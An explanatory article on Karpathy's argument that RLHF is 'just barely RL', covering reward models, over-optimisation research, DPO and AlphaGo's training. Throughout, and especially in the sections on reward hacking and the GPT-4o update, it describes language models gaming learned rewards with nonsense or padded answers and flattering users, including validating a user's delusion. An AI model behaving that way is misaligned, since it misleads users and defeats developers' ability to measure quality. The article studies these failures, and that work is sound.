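# Andrej Karpathy's "RLHF is just barely RL"

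## What did Karpathy argue in August 2024?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second neural network learns to predict those picks, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second network scores highly. The method reached a wide public with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of that release.

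Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, joined the pre-training team of the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). On 7 August 2024, a few weeks after founding an AI education company, he published a long post on X titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. He called it a "rant", and its thesis was "RL is powerful. RLHF is not."

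### The training stages he assumes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy tries something and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. The policy can learn without being shown the right move, but it needs a reward, and most of Karpathy's complaint is about where that reward comes from. In a board game, the reward comes from the rules. A Go program can play a game to the end (a "rollout") and receive, say, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

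A language model goes through two other training stages before RLHF. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. After this stage alone, a model continues text and does not really answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and a remark about the Gregorian calendar.

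Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by people, and the model learns to imitate those answers token by token. RLHF follows and works on whole answers. Lambert explains that SFT gives the model one particular response to copy, while RLHF shows it what a better response looks like and which kinds of response to avoid. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through all of these stages, completes the same prompt about 2006 with two tidy sentences naming Bush and his dates in office.

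Karpathy called RLHF the third and last major stage of training a language model. Models were usually trained that way in mid-2024, but developers have since added a stage of RL on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### How comparisons become a reward

A conversation has no final score like that of a Go game, so the developers have to build a reward. They could ask people to score each answer out of ten, but one person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central move of RLHF as replacing such scores with comparisons, in which a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better.

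A reward model turns these choices back into numbers. It is a neural network, usually itself a language model, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 3.2 and answer B a score of 2.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. So the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores would mean 50%, and a difference of 2 would mean 88%.

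Training makes these predictions less wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, defines the penalty to minimise as the binary cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picked A in the example, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picked B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the training algorithm shifts the network's weights to narrow the gap between the two scores. Where 73 labellers in 100 prefer A, the gap that fits best is 1. A reward model therefore learns to match people's preferences on average, including where people disagree.

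The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predictions. The scores also have no maximum, whereas a Go program cannot do better than win. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, notes that Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded and noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

Once the reward model is in place, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the feedback typically arrives once, at the end of the answer. In that respect, the set-up resembles a game of Go. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small because a large update from a noisy estimate can destroy the model, according to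 *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

Developers normally add a second restraint. They have the algorithm maximise

r − β × KL

in place of r alone. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. An answer with a splendid score that the original model would almost never have written thus loses some of its appeal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this penalty as part of what RLHF is. Karpathy does not discuss it in his post.

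### AlphaGo trained by vibe check

Karpathy argues mainly through a thought experiment about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. He presents AlphaGo as a case of "actual RL" in which the computer played games, trained on the rollouts that won, and eventually surpassed people. AlphaGo's real training history is somewhat more mixed. He then asks what would have happened if DeepMind had used RLHF instead.

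First, human labellers would compare two board positions and pick the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, the engineers would train a reward model to imitate those judgements. Karpathy calls this model a "vibe check". It scores how good a position looks to people, and nobody plays the game out to see who wins. Finally, the engineers would run RL against the reward model, and the program would learn "to play the moves that lead to good vibes".

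Karpathy's post gives two separate reasons why this would have led nowhere interesting. The first is that the vibes could mislead, because the program is trained on "a crappy proxy objective" instead of on winning. For example, a position can look solid and still be lost because a large group of stones is one move short of safety. If labellers overlook this, the reward model learns to score such positions highly, and the program then steers towards them.

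He considers the other reason "much worse", which is that RL would quickly find positions that are adversarial examples to the reward model, inputs to which a neural network gives a badly wrong score. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 possible arrangements, or about 10^172 (not all of them legal). With 100,000 comparisons, the reward model is trained on at most 200,000 of them. It has to extrapolate to the rest, and a big network can do that in many different ways. Karpathy speaks of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is realistic for language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, OpenAI tried reward models of up to 175 billion parameters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, and settled on 6 billion because the larger ones were unstable and expensive.

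Some bad positions among the unfamiliar ones will get a very high score by chance. A person playing normal games might never reach one, but RL searches for high scores, so it tends to find these positions.

Karpathy separates two problems. Misleading vibes are the labellers' own errors, which would remain even if the reward model copied their judgments perfectly. Adversarial examples are positions that the labellers would reject at once, but that the reward model scores highly because it copies their judgments imperfectly.

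### From Go to chatbots

Karpathy thinks both problems apply to large language models (LLMs) "in the exact same way", to the point that he is sometimes "a bit surprised RLHF works for LLMs at all". Each of his claims about chatbots builds on the previous one.

Karpathy starts with the chatbot's reward model, which is a proxy because it scores answers by whether human raters tend to like that kind of answer rather than by whether they solve the problem. A labeller who never runs the code may prefer a fluent, confident explanation of a software bug to a correct one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists verbosity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the habits that RLHF can amplify in this way.

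Karpathy also writes that if RLHF training runs too long, the assistant may start answering many different prompts with something like "The the the the the the". These answers look ridiculous to a person, but the reward model gives such adversarial examples excellent scores because they lie far outside its training data.

Karpathy grants that it helps to add the nonsense answers to the reward model's training set with low ratings, but he argues that the problem will remain because the next run will find different adversarial examples. Retraining of this general kind is common practice. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes an iterative process in which developers refine the reward model with outputs from the updated language model and new human feedback, improving both models over time.

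Karpathy therefore concludes that developers can run RLHF for "a few hundred/thousand steps" and then have to stop, because the language model will begin to game the reward model. He gives no measurements for this. The contrast with AlphaGo matters most to him here, and he writes that RLHF is "not RL like AlphaGo was". A program rewarded for winning can keep training for as long as it gets better at winning, but one rewarded by a vibe check has to stop early to keep its gains.

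### What he said in favour of RLHF

Halfway through, the post changes direction. "And yet", Karpathy writes, RLHF is "a net helpful step" in building an assistant.

His favourite reason is what he calls the generator-discriminator gap. For many kinds of task, picking the best of a few candidate answers is much easier than writing the ideal answer. His example is a request for a poem about paperclips. SFT needs somebody to write a good poem, which an average labeller will struggle to do. RLHF makes better use of the labeller's effort, because they only have to read a few poems and choose the best.

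Karpathy more tentatively suggests a second benefit, that RLHF may reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. If the reward model is strong enough to detect made-up facts during training, it can give those answers a low reward, and the language model will learn to avoid stating facts when its confidence is low. He says that a proper treatment would need its own post and does not elaborate. He concludes that "RLHF *is* net useful, but it's not RL." This is slightly stronger than the claim in his title, that RLHF is "just barely RL."

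Readers who met the argument second-hand mostly missed that Karpathy thought RLHF worth using. Willison (2024), a software developer with a widely read blog, posted an excerpt on 8 August that included the vibe check, the gaming of the reward model and the difficulty of finding real rewards, but replaced the favourable passage with an ellipsis. The newsletter AI News' *Too Cheap To Meter* (2024) summarised the post as an account of RLHF's limitations. A news report, The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*, described Karpathy as seeing RLHF more as a bottleneck and a stopgap, and also left out his support for using it. Stopgap is a fair word for part of his view, since he plainly hoped for something better, but he was not advising anyone to drop RLHF.

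### What "actual" RL would take

In his last paragraph, Karpathy wrote that, as of August 2024, no one had convincingly demonstrated "production-grade *actual* RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale. This claim is narrower than saying that nobody had ever trained a language model on a real reward. In an open domain, such as everyday conversation or office work, requests can be about anything. Go is closed by comparison, with constrained dynamics and a reward that is, in his words, "cheap to evaluate and impossible to game".

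Karpathy gives four examples of tasks for which an objective reward is hard to define: summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a failed software installation, telling a joke, and rewriting some Java code in Python. He does not rank them, but they are not equally hard. A computer can run the Python and compare its output with that of the original Java, but no comparable test exists for the joke. Karpathy says that finding objective rewards for such tasks is "not in principle impossible" but not trivial, and that it will take some creative thinking.

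Karpathy ends by predicting that if someone convincingly solves the reward problem, they will be able to train a language model with the kind of RL that took AlphaGo past human players. He gives no date for this, but writes that such a model "would have a real shot of beating humans in open-domain problem solving".

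## Does a reward model break when it is optimised hard?

Karpathy gave no measurements to support his estimate that RLHF has to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Researchers had already published some, and they have published many more since. Most of these measurements are relevant to only one of his two complaints, so it helps to name each one.

Rater errors are the labellers' own misjudgements, and copying errors are the reward model's failures to match the labellers' judgements. More comparisons reduce only copying errors.

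John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of PPO, had raised this worry a year earlier in a conference talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023). He described RLHF as "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. According to Interconnects' report on the talk, *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Schulman defined over-optimisation as optimising a proxy in a way that first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. He said one sign of this was repetitive answers, which resemble Karpathy's "The the the".

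Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy and is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised language model earns better scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track quality. Such scores come from reward hacking, in which the language model earns a high reward without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by padding its answers.

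### An experiment with an artificial rater

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Asking people to judge a model's answers repeatedly during training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

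They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

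best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

RL: d(a − b·log d)

Here a governs how fast quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.75 at d = 1 and a peak of 1 at d = 2. The gain falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and zero at d = 4, and by d = 5 the answers are worse than before optimisation. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so with these values the gain is largest when choosing among about 150 answers and disappears at about 24 million. The RL curve falls more gently after its peak, and its gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the constants, compared with exactly twice for best-of-n.

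Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Their paper follows the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" through the process. From 10 attempts, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 attempts, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for individual questions are noisy, and from 30,000 attempts the proxy picked an answer about a pothole that the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Anyone who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge, but the pothole counts as an improvement in this experiment because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

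The design can therefore detect only copying errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. Real labellers may choose answers that merely appear to match what they want, and the set-up does not capture that.

Gao and colleagues explain why the curve turns down. If the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any rise in the proxy score is real and half is noise. Such noise slows improvement but can never reverse it. They attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Karpathy makes the same argument about unfamiliar Go positions. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately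 manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

Direct alignment methods such as DPO have the same problem, even though they train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the RL formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

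### Human labels and longer runs

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for over-optimisation using real human comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to Lambert, they split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They ran RL against one model and used the other only to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because people supplied the labels. However, the test can only detect where a reward model fails to match the raters' preferences. If the raters favoured flattery, both halves of the data would reflect it and the test would miss it.

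In late 2024, Hou, Du and colleagues tested much larger models in *Does RLHF Scale?*, training more than 20 with between 9 and 200 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests also shrank from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect inaccuracies in the reward model. They mostly saw a plateau, which is milder than the collapse Karpathy described.

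ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, did see a decline. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an original million and got no improvement. Overall test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then slipped. The reward model gave the language model's answers higher scores than the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read the answers themselves and judged many of them to be worse than the reference answers, and the hacking tended to be more severe in answers with higher scores.

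Their comparison of reward types comes closest to testing Karpathy's contrast between RLHF and AlphaGo. On tasks scored by an ordinary learned reward model, test results improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. On tasks where a model compared each answer with a known correct one, results improved until about step 2,800. On tasks where a program checked the answer, results were still improving when training ended. The tasks also differed, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference, but the order is what Karpathy's argument implies.

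### When people approve of the wrong thing

Rater errors are harder to measure, because the obvious way to check an answer is to ask more raters. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Lambert cites a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. The model congratulated the user on "stepping into something very big".

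OpenAI traced the behaviour to its rewards. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, called any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*.

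People often like flattery, so a reward model that predicted their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings perfectly would still have pushed GPT-4o towards it. The checks before release had the same weakness, because they also used approval to judge a model trained for approval. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report, some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. The episode is not a clean experiment, since the update changed the balance between several rewards at once. Still, the reward model's errors in copying human preferences cannot alone explain why real users preferred the flattering version.

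It also casts doubt on Karpathy's ranking of the two problems. He thought adversarial examples were "much worse" than misleading vibes, which is plausible in Go. But a chatbot developer who sees "The the the the" knows at once that something has gone wrong. The sycophantic GPT-4o, however, passed its tests and reached a service that had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

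### How far the defences go

The standard defence is the penalty in the objective r − β × KL. The policy that maximises this objective exactly takes the probability the starting model gave to each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model would write a certain piece of nonsense once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. With β = 1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the nonsense still appears in only about one answer in 45,000. With β = 0.25, the factor is e^40, and the policy writes almost nothing else. The penalty protects against an error in the reward model only if β is large enough relative to the error, but a large β also limits good changes.

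Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty does more than slow the policy's movement away from its starting point. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

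Better reward models help more clearly. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, and beyond that they improved with more data. The returns diminish steeply, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which answer quality follows a normal distribution. The largest possible gain grows roughly as

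√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developers allow. Once log M is the smaller of the two, moving further from the starting model cannot bring any more real improvement. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%. They checked the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. For the smallest proxies plain log M did about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They have not yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

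Developers can also collect fresh labels on the answers the policy now writes and retrain the reward model, but Karpathy expected this remedy to fail "next time around". Gao and colleagues calculated that, if the constants in their RL formula stay the same from round to round, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gold score and moves the peak k times further out. On that calculation, Karpathy was right that new errors will appear each time, but each round still allows more useful training. This is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Shen and colleagues accept that repeated rounds reduce hacking, but they found that the policy's answers became steadily less varied during training, which limited further progress.

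Another approach is to combine several reward models, hoping they won't all make the same mistake. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared such an ensemble with a method of their own, SignCert-PO. RL makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average for that prompt, and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move an answer's score to the other side of the average. If that change is tiny, the method reduces the answer's influence on training or even reverses it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a separate, stronger judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a human-written reference answer.

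| Model and task | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On the instruction-following task, ordinary RL made both models worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. On summaries, SignCert-PO made a very large difference to the weakest model but very little to the stronger Qwen models. The ensemble, which used smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, did worse than ordinary RL on all three summary tests. SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

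Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, changed the reward model itself. They trained it to discard information that does not help predict preferences, then penalised the policy for answers that look like outliers in the reward model's internal representation. On helpfulness prompts with the Mistral-7B model, GPT-4 preferred their method's answers in 76% of comparisons with standard RLHF with a KL penalty, and preferred the standard method's answers in 9%. Against an ensemble, the figures were 48% and 16%. Without the outlier penalty, some hacking persisted on prompts about harmful requests.

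Shen and colleagues changed the training prompts instead. They kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the reward model gave the lowest scores, because these showed less hacking, and began training with coding and mathematics. Human evaluators' overall score for their larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. That gain is modest compared with the others, but the results for SignCert-PO and for Miao and colleagues' method were judged by other models rather than by people. OpenAI could not have used any of these techniques to discover that its users enjoyed flattery.

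### A few hundred or a few thousand steps?

Karpathy's estimate has held up well as an order of magnitude. ByteDance's learned reward model stopped helping at around step 2,100. Hou and colleagues collected a little over 200,000 prompts and used 128 per update, so one pass takes about 1,600 updates. Most of the benefit came early. The 150,000 samples in Bai and colleagues' test would make about 600 updates, assuming 256 samples per update.

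The number of steps is only a rough guide, because updates vary in size. The limit depends on how far the policy has moved and how good the reward model is, and developers can extend it by improving the reward model or refreshing its labels. What Karpathy describes beyond the limit is also more extreme than most of what researchers report. Lambert does mention models that repeat rare tokens because of quirks in the reward model. More often, the hacked answers are readable but too long, too cautious or full of stock patterns that score well.

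Lambert goes further than Karpathy. He calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model, and concludes that RLHF can never fully solve the problem. A 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, gives him some support. It shows that, except in trivial cases, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons is unlikely to do that. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived also supports him, since it applies however developers use their comparisons. But quality need not fall once training reaches that ceiling. Hou and colleagues mostly saw scores level off, and in some settings SignCert-PO avoided the collapse seen with ordinary RL. Lambert's claim is therefore strongest if it means that a policy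 trained on a learned reward will eventually reach a limit, even though better methods can move that limit and soften what happens beyond it.

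## Is RLHF really not RL, and how did others respond?

Karpathy's slogan can be read as a claim about what kind of algorithm RLHF is, or about how much RLHF can improve a model. The measurements of over-optimisation are relevant only to the second reading.

### A definition or a claim about power

As a definition, the slogan is wrong, because learning from a reward by trial and error is RL wherever the reward comes from. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wrote that once a learned model supplies the rewards, "we are left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem", which they solved with two standard algorithms, A2C and TRPO, at settings that had worked for ordinary rewards. They thanked Karpathy for reading a draft, so he knew this work early. In his own post, he also writes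 that the last step of the method is to "run RL" on the reward model.

The timing of the reward does not separate RLHF from Go either, since it comes only at the end in both. A chatbot writing a single answer faces a simpler problem than a Go player, because no opponent interferes between one word and the next, but RL textbooks cover such one-shot problems too.

The claim about power is more interesting, and it is probably what Karpathy meant by "RL is powerful. RLHF is not." On this reading, the problem is the learned reward that RLHF maximises, which cannot support long training, rather than the RL algorithm.

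### RLHF without the RL

By August 2024 developers could already train on human preferences with no RL at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had shown how to do it with a method now known as DPO. They began from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y to a certain prompt, and π₀(y) is the starting model's, that solution is

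π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Developers cannot use this formula directly, because the rescaling factor Z is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged it to give the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Any policy is therefore the ideal policy for some reward, and its probabilities reveal that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

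P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Training adjusts the language model itself until this formula predicts the labellers' choices, using the same cross-entropy penalty used to train a reward model. Suppose β is 0.5 and the labeller chose A. At the start both ratios are 1, so the formula gives 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the formula gives sigmoid(0.5 × ln 4), or 67%, and the penalty falls to 0.41. The model writes no new answers during training, so there is no trial and error. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and did at least as well at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

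DPO seems to make the RL in RLHF dispensable, since it replaces it with a simple classification task. Some people now use "RLHF" for DPO as well, and in that usage "it's not RL" is literally true. But DPO's derivation works for any reward function, including a perfectly accurate one, so it cannot show that human preferences make a poor reward. DPO and RL also share an optimum only in theory. With limited data, a policy that keeps trying new answers may learn different behavior from one trained on a fixed set.

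Later experiments by Rafailov and others found that DPO models still over-optimise, even though DPO has no RL loop. The weakness seems to come from learning a reward from a limited set of preferences. That supports Karpathy's argument that RLHF is less powerful than true RL, but makes his title rather misleading.

### How AlphaGo learned

Karpathy says that AlphaGo "was trained with actual RL", which is true of only part of it. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was first trained to imitate people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human expert's next move 57% of the time. They then used RL to improve a copy of the network, which played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and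 −1 for a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The finished AlphaGo searched through possible continuations to choose its moves, and it used the imitator to suggest moves for that search. The imitator worked better there than the RL network, even though the RL network was stronger. Silver and colleagues presume the imitator did better because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

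AlphaGo also had a learned judge, the value network, which looked at a board and estimated who would win. Its estimate resembled a vibe check, but its training labels came from game results rather than human judgments. The RL network played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each. If a group of stones looks safe but isn't, a human labeller may miss it, but the player who owns the group will tend to lose the game.

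Game results are also easy to generate. When DeepMind first trained the value network on human games, the network memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. When it was trained on self-play games instead, the figures were 0.226 and 0.234. DeepMind could fix the problem by letting a computer play more games, whereas an RLHF developer who needs more human labels has to pay more people. During its search, AlphaGo also averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played out to the end, and this mixture beat versions that used only one of the two.

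AlphaGo Zero comes much closer to Karpathy's description. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it from random play, without any human games. At each move the program searched ahead, and its network learned to predict the move the search would choose and the eventual winner. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what people would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

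A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and went through 3.1 million updates. Karpathy put the limit for RLHF at a few hundred or a few thousand updates, though updates in Go and in language models are not equivalent.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained the program's strength by its freedom from "the limits of human knowledge". But its predecessors also surpassed human play, even though they learned from human data. AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm with human data, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games before losing to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The human games in AlphaGo's history therefore do little to weaken Karpathy's comparison. They even make it closer, because a language model also starts by imitating people. All these programs could surpass human play because the rules of Go determined who had won.

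### The nearest real experiment

Nobody seems to have trained AlphaGo on human comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues did something similar with simulated robots and Atari games. They hid the true score from the policy being trained. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it, and the contractors kept receiving clips of the policy's latest behaviour. Because these tasks have a true score, the researchers could compare the results with ordinary RL.

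On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched RL on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the humans with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. With 1,400 of these labels, the policy did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Training on a proxy is therefore not always worse than training on the real goal.

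The Atari results were more mixed. With artificial labels, the policy matched or came close to ordinary RL on Pong and BeamRider but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Policies trained on 5,500 human labels mostly did about as well as those trained on artificial ones, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels beat the ordinary RL algorithm it was compared with. Random exploration seldom leads to overtaking another car, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards it.

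The method could also teach behaviors that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

Training went badly when Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning and did not update the reward model. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same sequence in endless volleys. The labels were artificial and agreed with the true score, so human misjudgement cannot explain the failure. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of the goal. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

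This is a small example of Karpathy's problem of unfamiliar positions. Collecting new labels as the policy changes, which he expected to fail, worked well enough for many of these tasks. I think this is weak evidence that it would work for Go, because anyone can see whether a robot has fallen over, but only a strong player can tell who is ahead in a complicated Go position.

 

The design also helped the labellers by showing them clips of behaviour, whereas those in Karpathy's thought experiment would see single board positions. In the robotics tasks, the reward model learned significantly more from a comparison of clips than from a comparison of single frames. None of the tasks required the policy to surpass its labellers' understanding of success, though for Karpathy the ability to do so was the whole attraction of RL.

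### When approval is close to the goal

The backflip illustrates what Karpathy calls the generator-discriminator gap. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, but anyone can recognise one. His paperclip poem illustrates the same gap. If a model writes a good poem about paperclips once in five attempts, four attempts will include at least one good poem about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and a labeller who could never have written it can still pick it out. RLHF can then train the model to write such poems more often.

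The gap only helps if the labeller can recognise a good answer. That is fairly safe to assume for a poem, but not for a long computer program unless the labeller runs it.

Karpathy's phrase "vibe check" is also open to objection. A joke succeeds if people find it funny, and much the same is true of a poem or a friendly tone. Karpathy lists telling a joke among the tasks that lack an objective reward, but human approval may be the most suitable reward for it. This objection applies only to his complaint that the vibes are misleading. A reward model can still copy people's sense of humour badly, and a policy can still exploit its mistakes.

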